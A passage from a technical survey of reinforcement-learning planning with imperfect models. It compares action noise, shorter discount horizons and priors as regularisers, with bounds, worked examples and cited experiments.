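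Smoothing does little harm when rewards and transitions change gradually with the action. For that case, *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) proves a bound, in terms of σ, on the difference between smoothed and original action values. The drone example falls outside this case because its spike is abrupt.

### Linear systems

There is an important class of problems in which Gaussian action noise has no effect on the plan at all. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the state and the action, and the agent minimises a quadratic cost. Take a single state variable $x$ and action $u$, with $x' = ax + bu$ and a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ at each step. The future cost of being in state $x$ has the form $Px^2$ plus a constant. If noise $e$ with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs the action, the average future cost is

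$$\mathbb{E}\left[P\,(ax + b(u+e))^2\right] = P\,(ax+bu)^2 + P\,b^2\sigma^2.$$

The last term is the same for every $u$, and the noise also adds a fixed $\sigma^2$ to the cost of the action itself, so the best action does not change. For $a = b = 1$, the best action is $u = -0.618x$ at every noise level.

Suppose the model underestimates $b$, so the action has a stronger effect than predicted. Each step multiplies the state by $1 - 0.618b$, where $b$ is the real value, so the state doesn't grow as long as $b$ is below 3.24. Planning with more Gaussian noise doesn't change that limit.

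Multiplicative noise does move it. Here the random disturbance is proportional to the state or the action, as if the coefficients $a$ and $b$ themselves varied from step to step. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2020), in *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise*, use it to stand for uncertainty about the model. If $b$ varies around its estimate with variance β, the average future cost gains a term $P\beta u^2$, which penalises large actions. The best action becomes

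$$u = -\frac{abP}{1 + (b^2 + \beta)P}\,x,$$

where $P$ also depends on β. For $a = b = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $P$ rises from 1.62 to 2 and the best action is $u = -0.5x$. This weaker response stays stable for any real $b$ up to 4.

A model's error is constant, whereas the noise in this calculation changes at every step. Gravell and colleagues prove that protection against the one gives some protection against the other. In the simplest case, the agent's policy multiplies the state by a factor $A$ at each step, and random variation with variance α is added to that factor. If the average squared state still shrinks to zero, the system is also stable under any constant error in the factor of size up to

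$$\sqrt{A^2 + \alpha} - |A|.$$

With $A = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, this guarantees stability for a constant error of up to 0.117, but with $\alpha = 0$ it gives no guarantee. *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) sets the size and direction of the noise by resampling the data and measuring how much the estimated coefficients vary. Unlike action noise, this noise reflects what the agent doesn't know about its environment.

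Replacing whole actions at random, as in an ε-greedy policy, gives a third result. Let the random action have mean 0 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, again with $a = b = 1$. Some later corrections will not happen, so the long-run penalty for a deviation from zero is larger than before ($P$ rises to 1.91) and the best response is stronger, $u = -0.656x$. That policy is stable only if the real $b$ is below 3.05. In this example, the noise makes the plan slightly more sensitive to underestimating the effect of an action.

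### Data from a good policy

The factor of 0.72 assumes equally large errors for all actions. That is reasonable if the agent collected its data by acting at random, as in the experiments on small random MDPs, but many datasets come from a policy that was already good at the task. Suppose the data for some state contain 97 tries of the usual action and one try of each of three others, and every action really succeeds half the time. The estimated success rate of the usual action has a standard deviation of 0.05, and each of the others has one of 0.5. Scored without noise, the usual action carries only the first of these errors. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ its score has a standard deviation of

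$$\sqrt{0.7^2 \times \tfrac{0.25}{97} + 3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.25} \approx 0.094.$$

Averaging has nearly doubled the error, because 30 percent of the score now rests on three single observations.

Ordinary planning is also unsafe with such data. Each of the three rare actions has an even chance of looking perfect after one try, so there is a 7/8 chance that at least one does, and the planner will usually pick it. Noise does not prevent this, because noise in the current step never changes which action looks best. Noise also makes even a plan that stays close to the data depend on predictions for actions outside the data.

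In recent work on robots and world models, *Back on Track* (2026) uses planning to correct an existing policy. It supplements recordings of that policy with play data, which covers a wider range of actions. Its planner also samples candidates around the policy's own action, because implausible actions produce prediction errors that the search can exploit. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) shows that the model's average error on the first candidates a planner samples is at most its average error on the training data plus a penalty that grows with the mismatch between the distributions of the candidates and the training data. This bound covers a single prediction step and no longer applies directly once the planner refines its search. Still, it suggests that a user with data from a good policy could draw the random actions in noisy planning from an estimate of that policy instead of uniformly. The softened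 model allows this because it works with random actions from any fixed policy.

### Why no noise rate rules out misranking

The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* limits what any of these effects can achieve. It covers problems with finitely many states and actions in which the planner's set of policies contains an open set, meaning one that includes all sufficiently small adjustments of each member's action probabilities. In these problems, practically every wrong model misranks some pair of policies. The exceptions are when the learned model ranks all policies as the true model does, or when either model gives all policies the same value.

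The proof compares the directions in which a small adjustment to a policy raises its value fastest under each model. If these directions differ at some policy in the open set, some adjustment raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. Small steps forward and back along that adjustment then give two policies that the models rank in opposite order. Otherwise, the directions agree throughout the open set. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so this agreement extends to all policies. The two models then rank all policies alike, which is one of the exceptions.

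The theorem still applies when every action must have probability at least $\varepsilon/|A|$, for any ε below 1, because the uniformly random policy and all sufficiently small adjustments of it still qualify. A corollary shows that misranked pairs of policies also remain when the set is limited to policies whose value is within some fixed amount of the best, or to policies that take one action in each state with at least some fixed probability below 1.

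The argument from small adjustments doesn't work for the finite set of ε-greedy policies with one preferred action per state. A sufficiently accurate model ranks any finite set without reversals, because its errors are smaller than the smallest difference in value between two policies, but nobody knows that difference in advance. All of this is equally true of ordinary planning without noise, which also searches a finite set. The paper looks for a more general guarantee, but an earlier theorem about reward functions doesn't carry over to transition models. The theorem shows that, under mild conditions, a finite set of policies always allows a wrong but safe reward function, one that orders the policies differently without reversing any pair. For transition models, the paper constructs three policies that have the same order under every model, so no such alternative exists. That example is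 harmless because no model misranks the policies.

In another example from the paper, adapted here to ε-greedy policies, the model error does cause harm. An agent receives a reward of 1 for every step in a certain state. The safe action always keeps it there, and the risky action sends it to a dead end with probability 0.1. The learned model has the two actions swapped. At $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the safe action is worth 10 and always taking the risky one is worth 5.26, so certainty-equivalent planning picks the risky action and loses 4.74. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the agent takes its preferred action with probability 0.8, and the model's scores are 8.47 for preferring the risky action and 5.81 for preferring the safe one. The model still ranks the two actions in the wrong order, and does so at every noise rate below 1.

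The noise nevertheless reduces the largest difference between predicted and real value from 4.74 to 2.66. Arumugam and colleagues bound the loss from model error by twice this difference, so their bound improves even though the agent's choice does not. An agent that also acts with the noise loses 2.66 compared with the best ε-greedy policy, but one that drops the noise when it acts loses 4.74, the same as without noisy planning.

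## What noise costs in planning and in action

Planning with action noise loses some value even when the model is perfect, because the best policy is usually not a noisy one. This loss, called bias, is the real value of the best policy minus the real value of the best noisy policy, with its random actions counted. An agent that keeps the noise when it acts loses this full amount. An agent that drops the noise when it acts usually loses less, but it may still follow an overcautious plan.

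### A bound from the size of the rewards

Arumugam and colleagues bound the bias for any MDP whose rewards lie between 0 and $R$. (If a task has penalties, one can add a constant to every reward, and $R$ becomes the gap between the largest and smallest rewards.) They prove the bound by adding noise to the optimal policy. The result is one of the noisy policies, so the best noisy policy loses no more than this one does.

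Count the steps from $t = 0$. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{t+1}$ the agent has made no random draw up to and including step $t$, and has behaved exactly like the optimal policy. The proof treats all reward from the first random draw onward as zero. The average loss at step $t$ is then at most $\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^{t+1}\right)R$, and the discounted sum over all steps is

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} = \frac{\varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))}.$$

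At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$, no policy can be worth more than 100. The bound is about 92 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 50 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 9 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. It reaches half the maximum value when $\varepsilon$ is roughly $1-\gamma$, so on long tasks it is informative only for very small noise rates.

The simulation lemma, a standard result, gives an even looser bound. It limits how far a policy's value can differ between two models with similar rewards and transitions. For the real environment and a softened copy of it, the limit is $\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 1,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the excess to the usual proof, which adds a new error in probability at every step even after the total exceeds 1. Their corrected lemma is the tightest possible, and for a softened model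 it gives exactly the bound above.

The loss can come close to this bound in an environment full of traps. Suppose a state has four actions. One gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while the other three give 0 and send it permanently to a state with no reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the best noisy policy loses 89 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 43 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the three wrong actions still give 0 but leave the agent where it is, the losses drop to 7.5 and 0.75, although $R$, $\gamma$ and the bound are the same. The bound is loose here because it assumes that no mistake can be undone.

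### A bound from the cost of one mistake

Shani and colleagues replace the reward scale with the fragility measure described earlier, the average cost of a single random action:

$$L(s) = V^*(s) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Let $L$ be its largest value over all states, and $G$ the largest bias from any starting state. One noisy step followed by optimal play costs at most $\varepsilon L$. Continuing with noisy play costs at most a further $\gamma G$. So $G \le \varepsilon L + \gamma G$, which gives

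$$G \le \frac{\varepsilon L}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the example where mistakes only waste a step, $L$ is 0.75 and the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is 7.5, which equals the true loss. With the traps, $L$ is 75 and the bound is 750, above the maximum of 100. The bound based on $L$ is smaller than the other bound only when $L$ is below $R/(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 1$ is about 9.2 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 50 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

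Cliff walking, a common test problem, has both kinds of mistake. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid and must get from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling, either one ends the episode, and $\gamma = 0.99$. On open floor, a wrong move adds at most two steps, which lowers the value by about 2 percent, so $L(s)$ is at most 0.015. Next to the cliff, one random move in four is a fall, and $L(s)$ is about 0.5.

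If the whole grid were open floor, the bound at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would be 0.15. The cliff raises it to about 5, although no policy can lose more than 2. The bound is computed as if the agent were in the most dangerous state at every step, forever, even though the walk is short and the agent can avoid the edge. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an agent that walks ten steps along the edge falls about 22 percent of the time. One row higher, it falls only if it randomly moves down twice in quick succession, which happens less than 1 percent of the time on that stretch. The detour adds two steps, so the real bias is a few percent.

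Without a detour, the cost can be nearly everything. Shani and colleagues built a version in which the agent must get through a narrow passage beside the cliff to reach a goal worth 1. A few cells near the start pay a tiny reward, worth at most 0.01 in total. At a noise rate of 0.3, the best noisy plan is to stay on the near side and never try for the goal. Turning the noise off afterwards doesn't help, because the plan itself is to stay. (Lowering the noise rate only around the passage reduced this bias.)

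Using the bound requires some knowledge of the real environment, since $L$ depends on the real optimal values. A user may know roughly where mistakes are irreversible, which is easier to know than the values. Computing $L$ in the learned model is riskier, because a model that omits a cliff will give a low $L$ near the cliff's edge.

For an agent with imperfect value estimates, the full bound has a second term:

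$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2(1-\varepsilon)\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here δ is the largest error in the estimated values of the best noisy policy, and the agent prefers the actions that look best under those estimates. The factor $1-\varepsilon$ is there because a noisy agent carries out a mistaken preference only part of the time. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the second term from 19.8 to 17.8 and raises the first from 0 to $10L$. This improves the bound only if $L$ is below about 0.2.

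If δ stays fixed, the whole expression is linear in ε. It is smallest at $\varepsilon = 0$ if $L$ exceeds $2\gamma\delta$ and at $\varepsilon = 1$ if $L$ is below it, so a moderate amount of noise is never better than both extremes. Moderate noise can do better only if δ shrinks as ε grows, for instance because averaging over actions cancels errors. The second term also applies only while the agent keeps acting at random. Once the agent drops the noise, it acts on its mistaken preferences every time.

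### Dropping the noise after planning

If the model is perfect, dropping ε-greedy noise never lowers the agent's value. Shani and colleagues prove this by comparing the preferred action in each state with a random draw, with noisy behaviour following in both cases. The preferred action is worth at least as much as the average action because the planner chose it for its high value. Replacing the random draw with the preferred action at one step therefore cannot lower the agent's value, and neither can doing so at every step.

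Write $\pi$ for the noise-free policy and $\pi_\varepsilon$ for the same policy with noise. Let $g(s)$ be the value of the preferred action minus the average over all actions, with noisy behaviour afterwards. The gain from dropping the noise is

$$V^{\pi} - V^{\pi_\varepsilon} = \varepsilon\,(I-\gamma P^{\pi})^{-1} g.$$

The matrix sums $g$ along the noise-free agent's path, discounting later steps. The term $g$ is never negative in the process the planner used, so with a perfect model, both bounds on the bias also hold for an agent that drops the noise.

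Removing only part of the noise is also safe, but removing more doesn't always increase the gain. In an example from the same paper, the agent chooses between a first state worth 0.8 and a second state that gives a reward of 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. In the first step, noise sends the agent to the second state, where it always substitutes the wrong action. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the second state is worth only 0.75, so the agent plans to go to the first. Leaving out a common discount, this plan is worth 0.7875 with full noise, 0.81 with a noise rate of 0.1, and 0.8 with none. An agent that had planned without noise would have gone to the second state and received 1. Removing the noise after planning doesn't recover the 0.2 difference, just as it doesn't make the agent switch from the road to the ledge in the earlier example.

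When the model is wrong, the guarantee covers only the predicted values. In the earlier case where a wrong model makes the agent prefer a risky action to a safe one, removing noise of $\varepsilon = 0.4$ raises the predicted value from 8.47 to 10 but lowers the actual value from 5.81 to 5.26, because the random draws sometimes selected the safe action.

The formula for the gain also holds in the real environment if $g$ is computed from that environment's values, but $g$ can then be negative. Dropping the noise helps if the preferred actions beat random ones on average along the noise-free agent's path. Any plan worth executing should meet this condition, so dropping the noise is normally right, though it isn't guaranteed to help. The main reason to keep some noise is for exploration.

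Dropping the noise when acting weakens the theoretical guarantee. The bound in Arumugam and colleagues, bias plus model error, is for an agent that keeps acting at random. Lobel and Parr's lemma limits the difference in value between the noisy and noise-free versions of a policy to at most $\varepsilon R/((1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)))$. A bound for the noise-free agent can therefore include this amount twice. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second inclusion adds about 50 to the bound, on a scale where the maximum value is 100.

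Arumugam and colleagues do not state whether their agents kept the noise when acting in the experiments on random MDPs, but they probably dropped it. They measured loss with a formula from Jiang and colleagues that evaluates the planner's policy in the real environment, and a planner working in a softened model returns a single action for each state. The results also suggest that the noise was dropped, because the loss curve for the noise rate was nearly a mirror image of the one for the discount factor. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an agent that kept the noise would act uniformly at random, while a planner with a discount factor of 0 takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so their losses would normally be very different. If the noise only softened the transitions used in planning, both planners would choose the same actions.

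| Work | Policy in the bound | Policy in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Arumugam and colleagues | Noisy | Probably noise-free |
| Shani and colleagues | Noisy | Noisy in training, nearly or fully noise-free in tests |
| Rathnam and colleagues | No bound on the loss | Noise-free |

### Gaussian noise

Dropping Gaussian noise can hurt even if the model is perfect. Shani and colleagues give an example with a single decision, where the reward for action $u$ has two equal peaks near −1 and 1:

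$$r(u) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\left(e^{-(u-1)^2} + e^{-(u+1)^2}\right).$$

With noise of standard deviation 1, aiming at 0, halfway between the peaks, gives the best average reward, 0.23. Without the noise, an agent that still aims at 0 lands in the dip every time and gets 0.21, while aiming at either peak would give 0.29. With Gaussian noise, the planner picks the centre of a good region, and the centre may be a poor action. This can't happen with ε-greedy noise, because the preferred action is always the one with the highest value when executed. Dropping the noise is safe if, in every state, the value of executing an action is concave in the action, and so has no dips.

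Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients*, bound the loss of the noise-free policy directly. They study algorithms that improve a policy by small steps while adding noise of fixed size, as REINFORCE can. Suppose that changing the action by at most $x$ at every step changes the total return by at most $Kx$. With $d$ action dimensions and noise of standard deviation σ in each, the noisy and noise-free versions of any policy differ by at most $K\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Applying this once to the best noise-free policy and once to the best noisy one gives a loss of at most

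$$2K\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

after the agent drops the noise. In the worst case the loss is at least $0.28K\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, so only the constant could improve. In the example with two peaks, the bound is about 0.49 and the actual loss 0.08. On long tasks the bound can be very weak, because $K$ can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Less noise tightens the bound but slows the search. In Montenegro and colleagues' guarantee, the number of samples grows with the inverse cube of the permitted error if σ is fixed, and with at least the inverse fifth power if σ has to shrink along with the error. They present these rates as proof that the noise-free policy can approach the optimum, not as advice on setting σ. When such an algorithm plans inside a learned model, the samples are simulated, so needing more of them means more computing time. *Learning Deterministic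 Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the analysis to tasks with constraints, all of which the policy must still satisfy after the noise is removed.

### Experiments with the noise on and off

The main experiments by Shani and colleagues, from 2019, used learning algorithms of that time. In the Atari experiments mentioned earlier, the agents were trained at a noise rate of 0.01 and tested at 0.001. On six simulated robot tasks from the MuJoCo physics simulator, they were trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 and tested without noise. The table compares test scores for the standard algorithms, which do not account for the noise when estimating future value, and the versions that learned chosen values.

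| Task | Standard algorithm | Chosen values |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 402 | 392 |
| Fishing Derby | −37 | −3 |
| Frostbite | 1,720 | 2,686 |
| Qbert | 15,627 | 16,082 |
| Riverraid | 9,049 | 12,846 |
| Ant | 1,611 | 1,754 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,729 | 4,579 |
| Hopper | 3,099 | 3,037 |
| Humanoid | 1,688 | 2,154 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 999 | 1,000 |
| Walker | 3,031 | 3,501 |

Agents that allowed for the noise scored higher on nine of the eleven tasks, though several of the differences are small, and the error ranges for Breakout and Qbert overlap. The team also picked Atari games in which one wrong action can end the episode, which probably favoured their method. These agents learned values without a transition model, so the scores are not evidence that noise protects a plan from model errors.

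The gap between training and test scores gives some idea of how much acting with noise lowers the score. All three algorithms scored higher in testing than in training on every task, 33 cases in total. The standard algorithm's score rose from 1,864 to 3,099 on Hopper, but only from 8,602 to 9,049 on Riverraid, where the training noise was already rare. The gains on the robot tasks had no guarantee, because the noise there was Gaussian.

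*Critic Regularized Regression* (2020), which introduced a method for learning policies from recorded data, found similar results in robot control when it compared the same policies with and without Gaussian noise. Turning the noise off rarely hurt performance. It often made little difference on simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but had a much larger effect on simulated humanoids, where a fall ends the task, as the bound based on $L$ would suggest.

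In *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026), a policy trained to predict actions directly succeeded in 81 percent of single attempts at a simulated tool-hanging task. Adding Gaussian noise of a fixed reference size reduced this to 79 percent, and doubling the noise reduced it to 55 percent. The policy was not designed to allow for noise, so the drop combines the unavoidable effect of random actions with the effect of not planning for them. Given eight attempts, the policy succeeded at least once in nearly every case at every noise level, so the noise did harm only when the first attempt had to succeed.

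## Noise, shorter horizons and priors compared

Two older remedies for planner overfitting are as easy to apply as action noise. One is to plan with a lower discount factor, and the other is to combine the data with a prior estimate of the transitions. All three methods give exactly the same plan in some environments. When their plans differ, the best method depends on where the model is wrong.

### Why a shorter horizon reduces overfitting

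Discount regularisation means planning with a discount factor $\gamma_p$ lower than the task's own $\gamma$, while still using $\gamma$ to compute the planning loss. Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit by counting the policies that are optimal for at least one possible transition function, with the states, actions and rewards fixed. At $\gamma_p = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy, barring ties. The set only grows as $\gamma_p$ rises. When $\gamma_p$ is close to 1, it contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ policies, unless every state offers the same highest reward. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies.

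The set never loses a policy as the discount factor rises, because slowing the environment down can cancel out the increase. If a policy is optimal at a discount factor of 0.5 for some transition function, it is also optimal at 0.9 in a slower environment, where the agent stays in place with probability 0.889 at every step and otherwise moves as before. Every policy's value at 0.9 in the slower environment is five times its value at 0.5 in the original, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

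The count enters a bound on the planning loss. Let the rewards be known and lie between 0 and $R$, let the agent have $n$ samples of every state-action pair, and let $|\Pi|$ be the number of policies counted at $\gamma_p$. With probability at least $1-q$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_p)}\,R \;+\; \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma_p)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{q}}.$$

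The first term covers the reward that the planner undervalues because of its shorter horizon, and it shrinks to zero as $\gamma_p$ approaches $\gamma$. The second term covers model error. For one state, action and policy, the estimated value of the next state is an average of $n$ samples, and a standard inequality limits how far such an average deviates from its expected value. The logarithm appears because this limit must hold for all states, actions and counted policies at once. The factor $1/(1-\gamma_p)^2$ arises because a longer horizon makes the values larger and gives the errors more steps to accumulate.

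The bound explains why the best $\gamma_p$ should rise with the amount of data, but it is far too loose to use for choosing a value. With 10 states, 2 actions, $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$, $q = 0.05$ and all 1,024 policies counted at every $\gamma_p$, the bound is smallest at $\gamma_p = 0.5$ for about 440 samples of each state-action pair, and at 0.9 for about 10,900. Even with 10,900 samples, it only guarantees a loss below 95, and the maximum possible loss is 100.

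In experiments, much less data was enough to justify those horizons. Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, the average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ was 0.99. For each MDP they generated 1,000 datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each with ten random actions, which gave 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair. They planned at eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99.

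The best planning discount averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65. It rose with the number of trajectories, both on average and within almost every individual MDP. So even with 25 samples per state-action pair, planning at the true discount factor was a mistake on average.

However, these MDPs probably make short horizons look better than they would in a maze or a long assembly task. They have so many random connections that the agent's current action has little effect on where it is a few steps later, so a planner loses little by ignoring the distant future.

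A second experiment used an exact model but an imprecise search, UCT, which samples possible futures from the current state to estimate the value of each action. On RockSample, a test problem with too many states for exact planning, searching to an intermediate depth always collected the most reward. The best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000. The errors came from sampling too few futures, which more computing time can fix.

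### Three methods in one formula

Rathnam and colleagues put all three methods in the form

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a) + \varepsilon\,X(s' \mid s,a),$$

so that they differ only in what the planner mixes into the learned model.

| Method | What $X$ is | Weight ε |
|---|---|---|
| Lower discount factor | Zeros | $(\gamma-\gamma_p)/\gamma$ |
| Prior | The prior's transitions | $m/(n+m)$ |
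| Action noise | The average over all actions in the state | The noise rate |

The zeros mean that the agent leaves the problem with probability ε at each step and receives no further reward. Planning with a discount factor of 0.792 when the task's is 0.99 is the same as planning with 0.99 and a 20 percent chance of leaving at each step.

The prior here is a Dirichlet distribution, which acts like a set of imaginary observations added to the real ones. In the table, $m$ is the number of imaginary observations and $n$ is the number of real ones for that state and action. A prior of 5 imaginary observations has a weight of 0.2 if the agent has tried the action 20 times in that state, and 0.5 if it has tried it 5 times. A uniform prior spreads the imaginary observations evenly over all states.

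### When noise equals a lower discount factor

Suppose rewards depend only on the state. Write $U(s' \mid s)$ for the distribution of next states after a random action in $s$, and $V$ for the value of a state in the softened model. The Bellman equation for noisy planning is then

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + (1-\varepsilon)\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)V(s') + \varepsilon\gamma\sum_{s'}U(s' \mid s)V(s').$$

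If a random action leads to the same distribution over next states from every state, the last sum is the same for every state and action. It then acts as a constant added to every reward, which raises the value of all policies equally and doesn't change which is best. Without it, the equation is the ordinary one with a discount factor of $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma$. Noisy planning and discount regularisation therefore give the same plan.

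*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that mixing in any distribution that is the same for all states and actions gives the same optimal policy as lowering the discount factor to $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma$. A uniform prior is one example, provided the agent has tried every action in every state equally often.

In such an environment, a small noise rate greatly shortens the horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is 100 steps. A noise rate of 0.1 is equivalent to lowering the discount factor to 0.891, which cuts the horizon to about 9 steps. The best planning discounts in the random MDPs, 0.4 to 0.65, would correspond to noise rates of about 0.6 down to 0.34.

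The condition holds only roughly in those MDPs. Each state has two actions with five possible next states each, so a random action can lead to about seven or eight of the ten states. This probably explains the nearly mirror-image loss curves in the tests by Arumugam and colleagues. If so, those tests provide little evidence of what noise can do that a lower discount factor cannot.

When rewards depend on the action, a planner that softens only the transitions matches discount regularisation exactly. The noisy Bellman equation requires softening the rewards as well, and a planner that does so matches one with both the lower discount factor and softened rewards.

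In most environments $U$ does depend on the state. On a grid, for example, a random move ends in a neighbouring square. The last term of the equation is then a bonus equal to $\varepsilon\gamma$ times the agent's expected value after one random action. So noisy planning amounts to using a lower discount factor and giving the agent extra reward for being in states where random actions do little harm.

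### The ledge and the road again

The earlier example shows the effect of this bonus. The ledge gives a reward of 10 after three exact steps, and the road gives 7 after six steps with any actions. A discount factor of 0.8 reduces the ledge's value to $10 \times 0.8^3 = 5.1$ and the road's to $7 \times 0.8^6 = 1.8$. Because the ledge is both shorter and more rewarding, no discount factor makes the planner choose the road, but noise of 0.2 does, as calculated earlier.

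With a prior, the scores depend on the data. If the prior counts as five observations and predicts a next state with no value, each step multiplies a plan's score by $n/(n+5)$, where $n$ is the number of real observations for that step.

| Planning method | Ledge | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty-equivalent | 10 | 7 | Ledge |
| Discount factor 0.8 | 5.1 | 1.8 | Ledge |
| Noise rate 0.2 | 6.1 | 7 | Road |
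| Prior; 2 tries per ledge step, 20 per road step | 0.2 | 1.8 | Road |
| Prior; 20 tries per ledge step, 2 per road step | 5.1 | 0.004 | Ledge |

The discount factor penalises long plans, noise penalises plans that need exact actions, and the prior penalises plans that rely on little data. Only the prior directly reflects how wrong the model is likely to be. The other two help to the extent that plans that are long or need exact actions rely on worse predictions.

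Discounting also protects against some errors that action noise doesn't. Suppose the model falsely predicts a reward of 12 at the end of the six-step road, where the real reward is 1. The agent takes the road under certainty-equivalent planning, and also under noisy planning at every noise rate. Any discount factor below about 0.94 keeps it on the ledge. This works only because the false reward is farther away than the ledge's real reward. If the false reward were one step away, a lower discount factor would make it relatively more attractive.

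### Tests in three environments

In 2021, Rathnam and colleagues used the common form to predict which method would do best on each of three small problems, then tested the predictions. Interconnected Grid has ten states with many connections between them, so they expected a uniform prior to suit it. Cliff Walk has a reward of −100 for falling and −1 for every other move until the agent reaches the goal, and they expected noise to keep the agent away from the edge. Two Goals is a row of squares with a reward of 0.1 at one end and 1 at the other, and they expected a lower discount factor to be best for weighing the two rewards.

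Each dataset was small, with 15 trajectories of 10 steps, or 25 trajectories of 20 steps for Cliff Walk. For each setting, the team generated 5,000 datasets, fitted a model to each and planned with a range of values of ε.

When the data came from random actions, all three predictions held, though the uniform prior's advantage on Interconnected Grid was small. The results changed as more of the recorded actions came from the optimal policy. On Cliff Walk, the problem that should suit noise best, the ranking reversed and noise no longer came first. On Two Goals, no method outperformed certainty-equivalent planning any more. The number and length of the trajectories affected the ranking much less.

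One reason for the reversal may be that, as described earlier, averaging over actions can add error when the data come from a good policy. Some of the measured loss may also come from the model's default for actions missing from the data, which assumed a reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of reaching every state. No real reward on Cliff Walk is above zero, so an untried action looked better than anything the agent had seen, and data from a good policy leave more actions untried.

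Rathnam and colleagues also expected the more flexible methods to do better with uneven data. A prior's weight can vary by state and action, and noise at least mixes in a different distribution in each state, while discounting treats all states and actions alike. The results on this point were inconclusive. The method that made the transition probabilities most accurate also did not always give the best plan.

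### Discounting regularises most where data are plentiful

The 2024 paper by Rathnam and colleagues studies uneven data more closely. Set the two weights in the earlier table equal, and a discount factor of $\gamma_p$ corresponds to a prior worth

$$m = \frac{\gamma-\gamma_p}{\gamma_p}\,n$$

observations. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma_p = 0.792$, $m$ is a quarter of $n$. The implied prior is worth 1 observation where the agent has 4, and 100 where it has 400. A sensible prior would keep the same strength everywhere and let the data outweigh it where there are enough of them. Discounting instead makes the prior stronger exactly where the model needs it least.

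Action noise with a single noise rate has the same flaw. It gives the average over actions a weight of ε whether the agent has tried the preferred action four times or 400.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect in algorithms that estimate values directly from recorded steps, without a transition model. For these algorithms, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to rescaling the rewards and step size and adding a penalty on the square of each estimated value. Each state's penalty is proportional to how often it appears in the data, so rarely visited states get little regularisation and unvisited ones get none. In tests on small grid worlds, a lower discount factor improved the value estimates most when there was little data and it was spread evenly over the states. It also helped more when the agent moved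 slowly between parts of the grid, so that a short recording covered little of the grid.

The remedy in the 2024 paper is a separate weight for each state and action. With a uniform prior over $N$ states, the expected squared error of the estimated transition probabilities is smallest at

$$\varepsilon^*(s,a) = \frac{K}{K+n}, \qquad K = \frac{\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,(1-T(s' \mid s,a))}{\sum_{s'} \left(\tfrac{1}{N}-T(s' \mid s,a)\right)^2}.$$

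The numerator of $K$ measures how random the outcome is, and the denominator measures how far the true distribution is from uniform. Suppose there are ten states and the action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Then $K = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25$, and the best weight is 0.56 after one try, 0.2 after five and 0.02 after fifty.

The formula requires the true probabilities, which the agent does not have. Substituting the estimated ones can fail badly, because after a single try the estimate gives one next state a probability of 1. That makes $K$ zero and removes the regularisation where the agent has the least data. In their experiments, Rathnam and colleagues instead drew many plausible transition functions given the data and chose the weight with the smallest error across them.

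They compared discounting, a uniform prior of fixed strength and the state-action-specific weights on four problems:

- **Random MDPs** of the kind Jiang and colleagues used. The fixed prior generally beat discounting, even though the data were only slightly uneven.
- **River Swim**, six states in a row where the agent must swim against a current to reach the larger reward. The fixed prior again did better than discounting, by a wide margin at some settings.
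- **GridWorld**, a four-by-four grid with random jumps. The two methods performed about equally.
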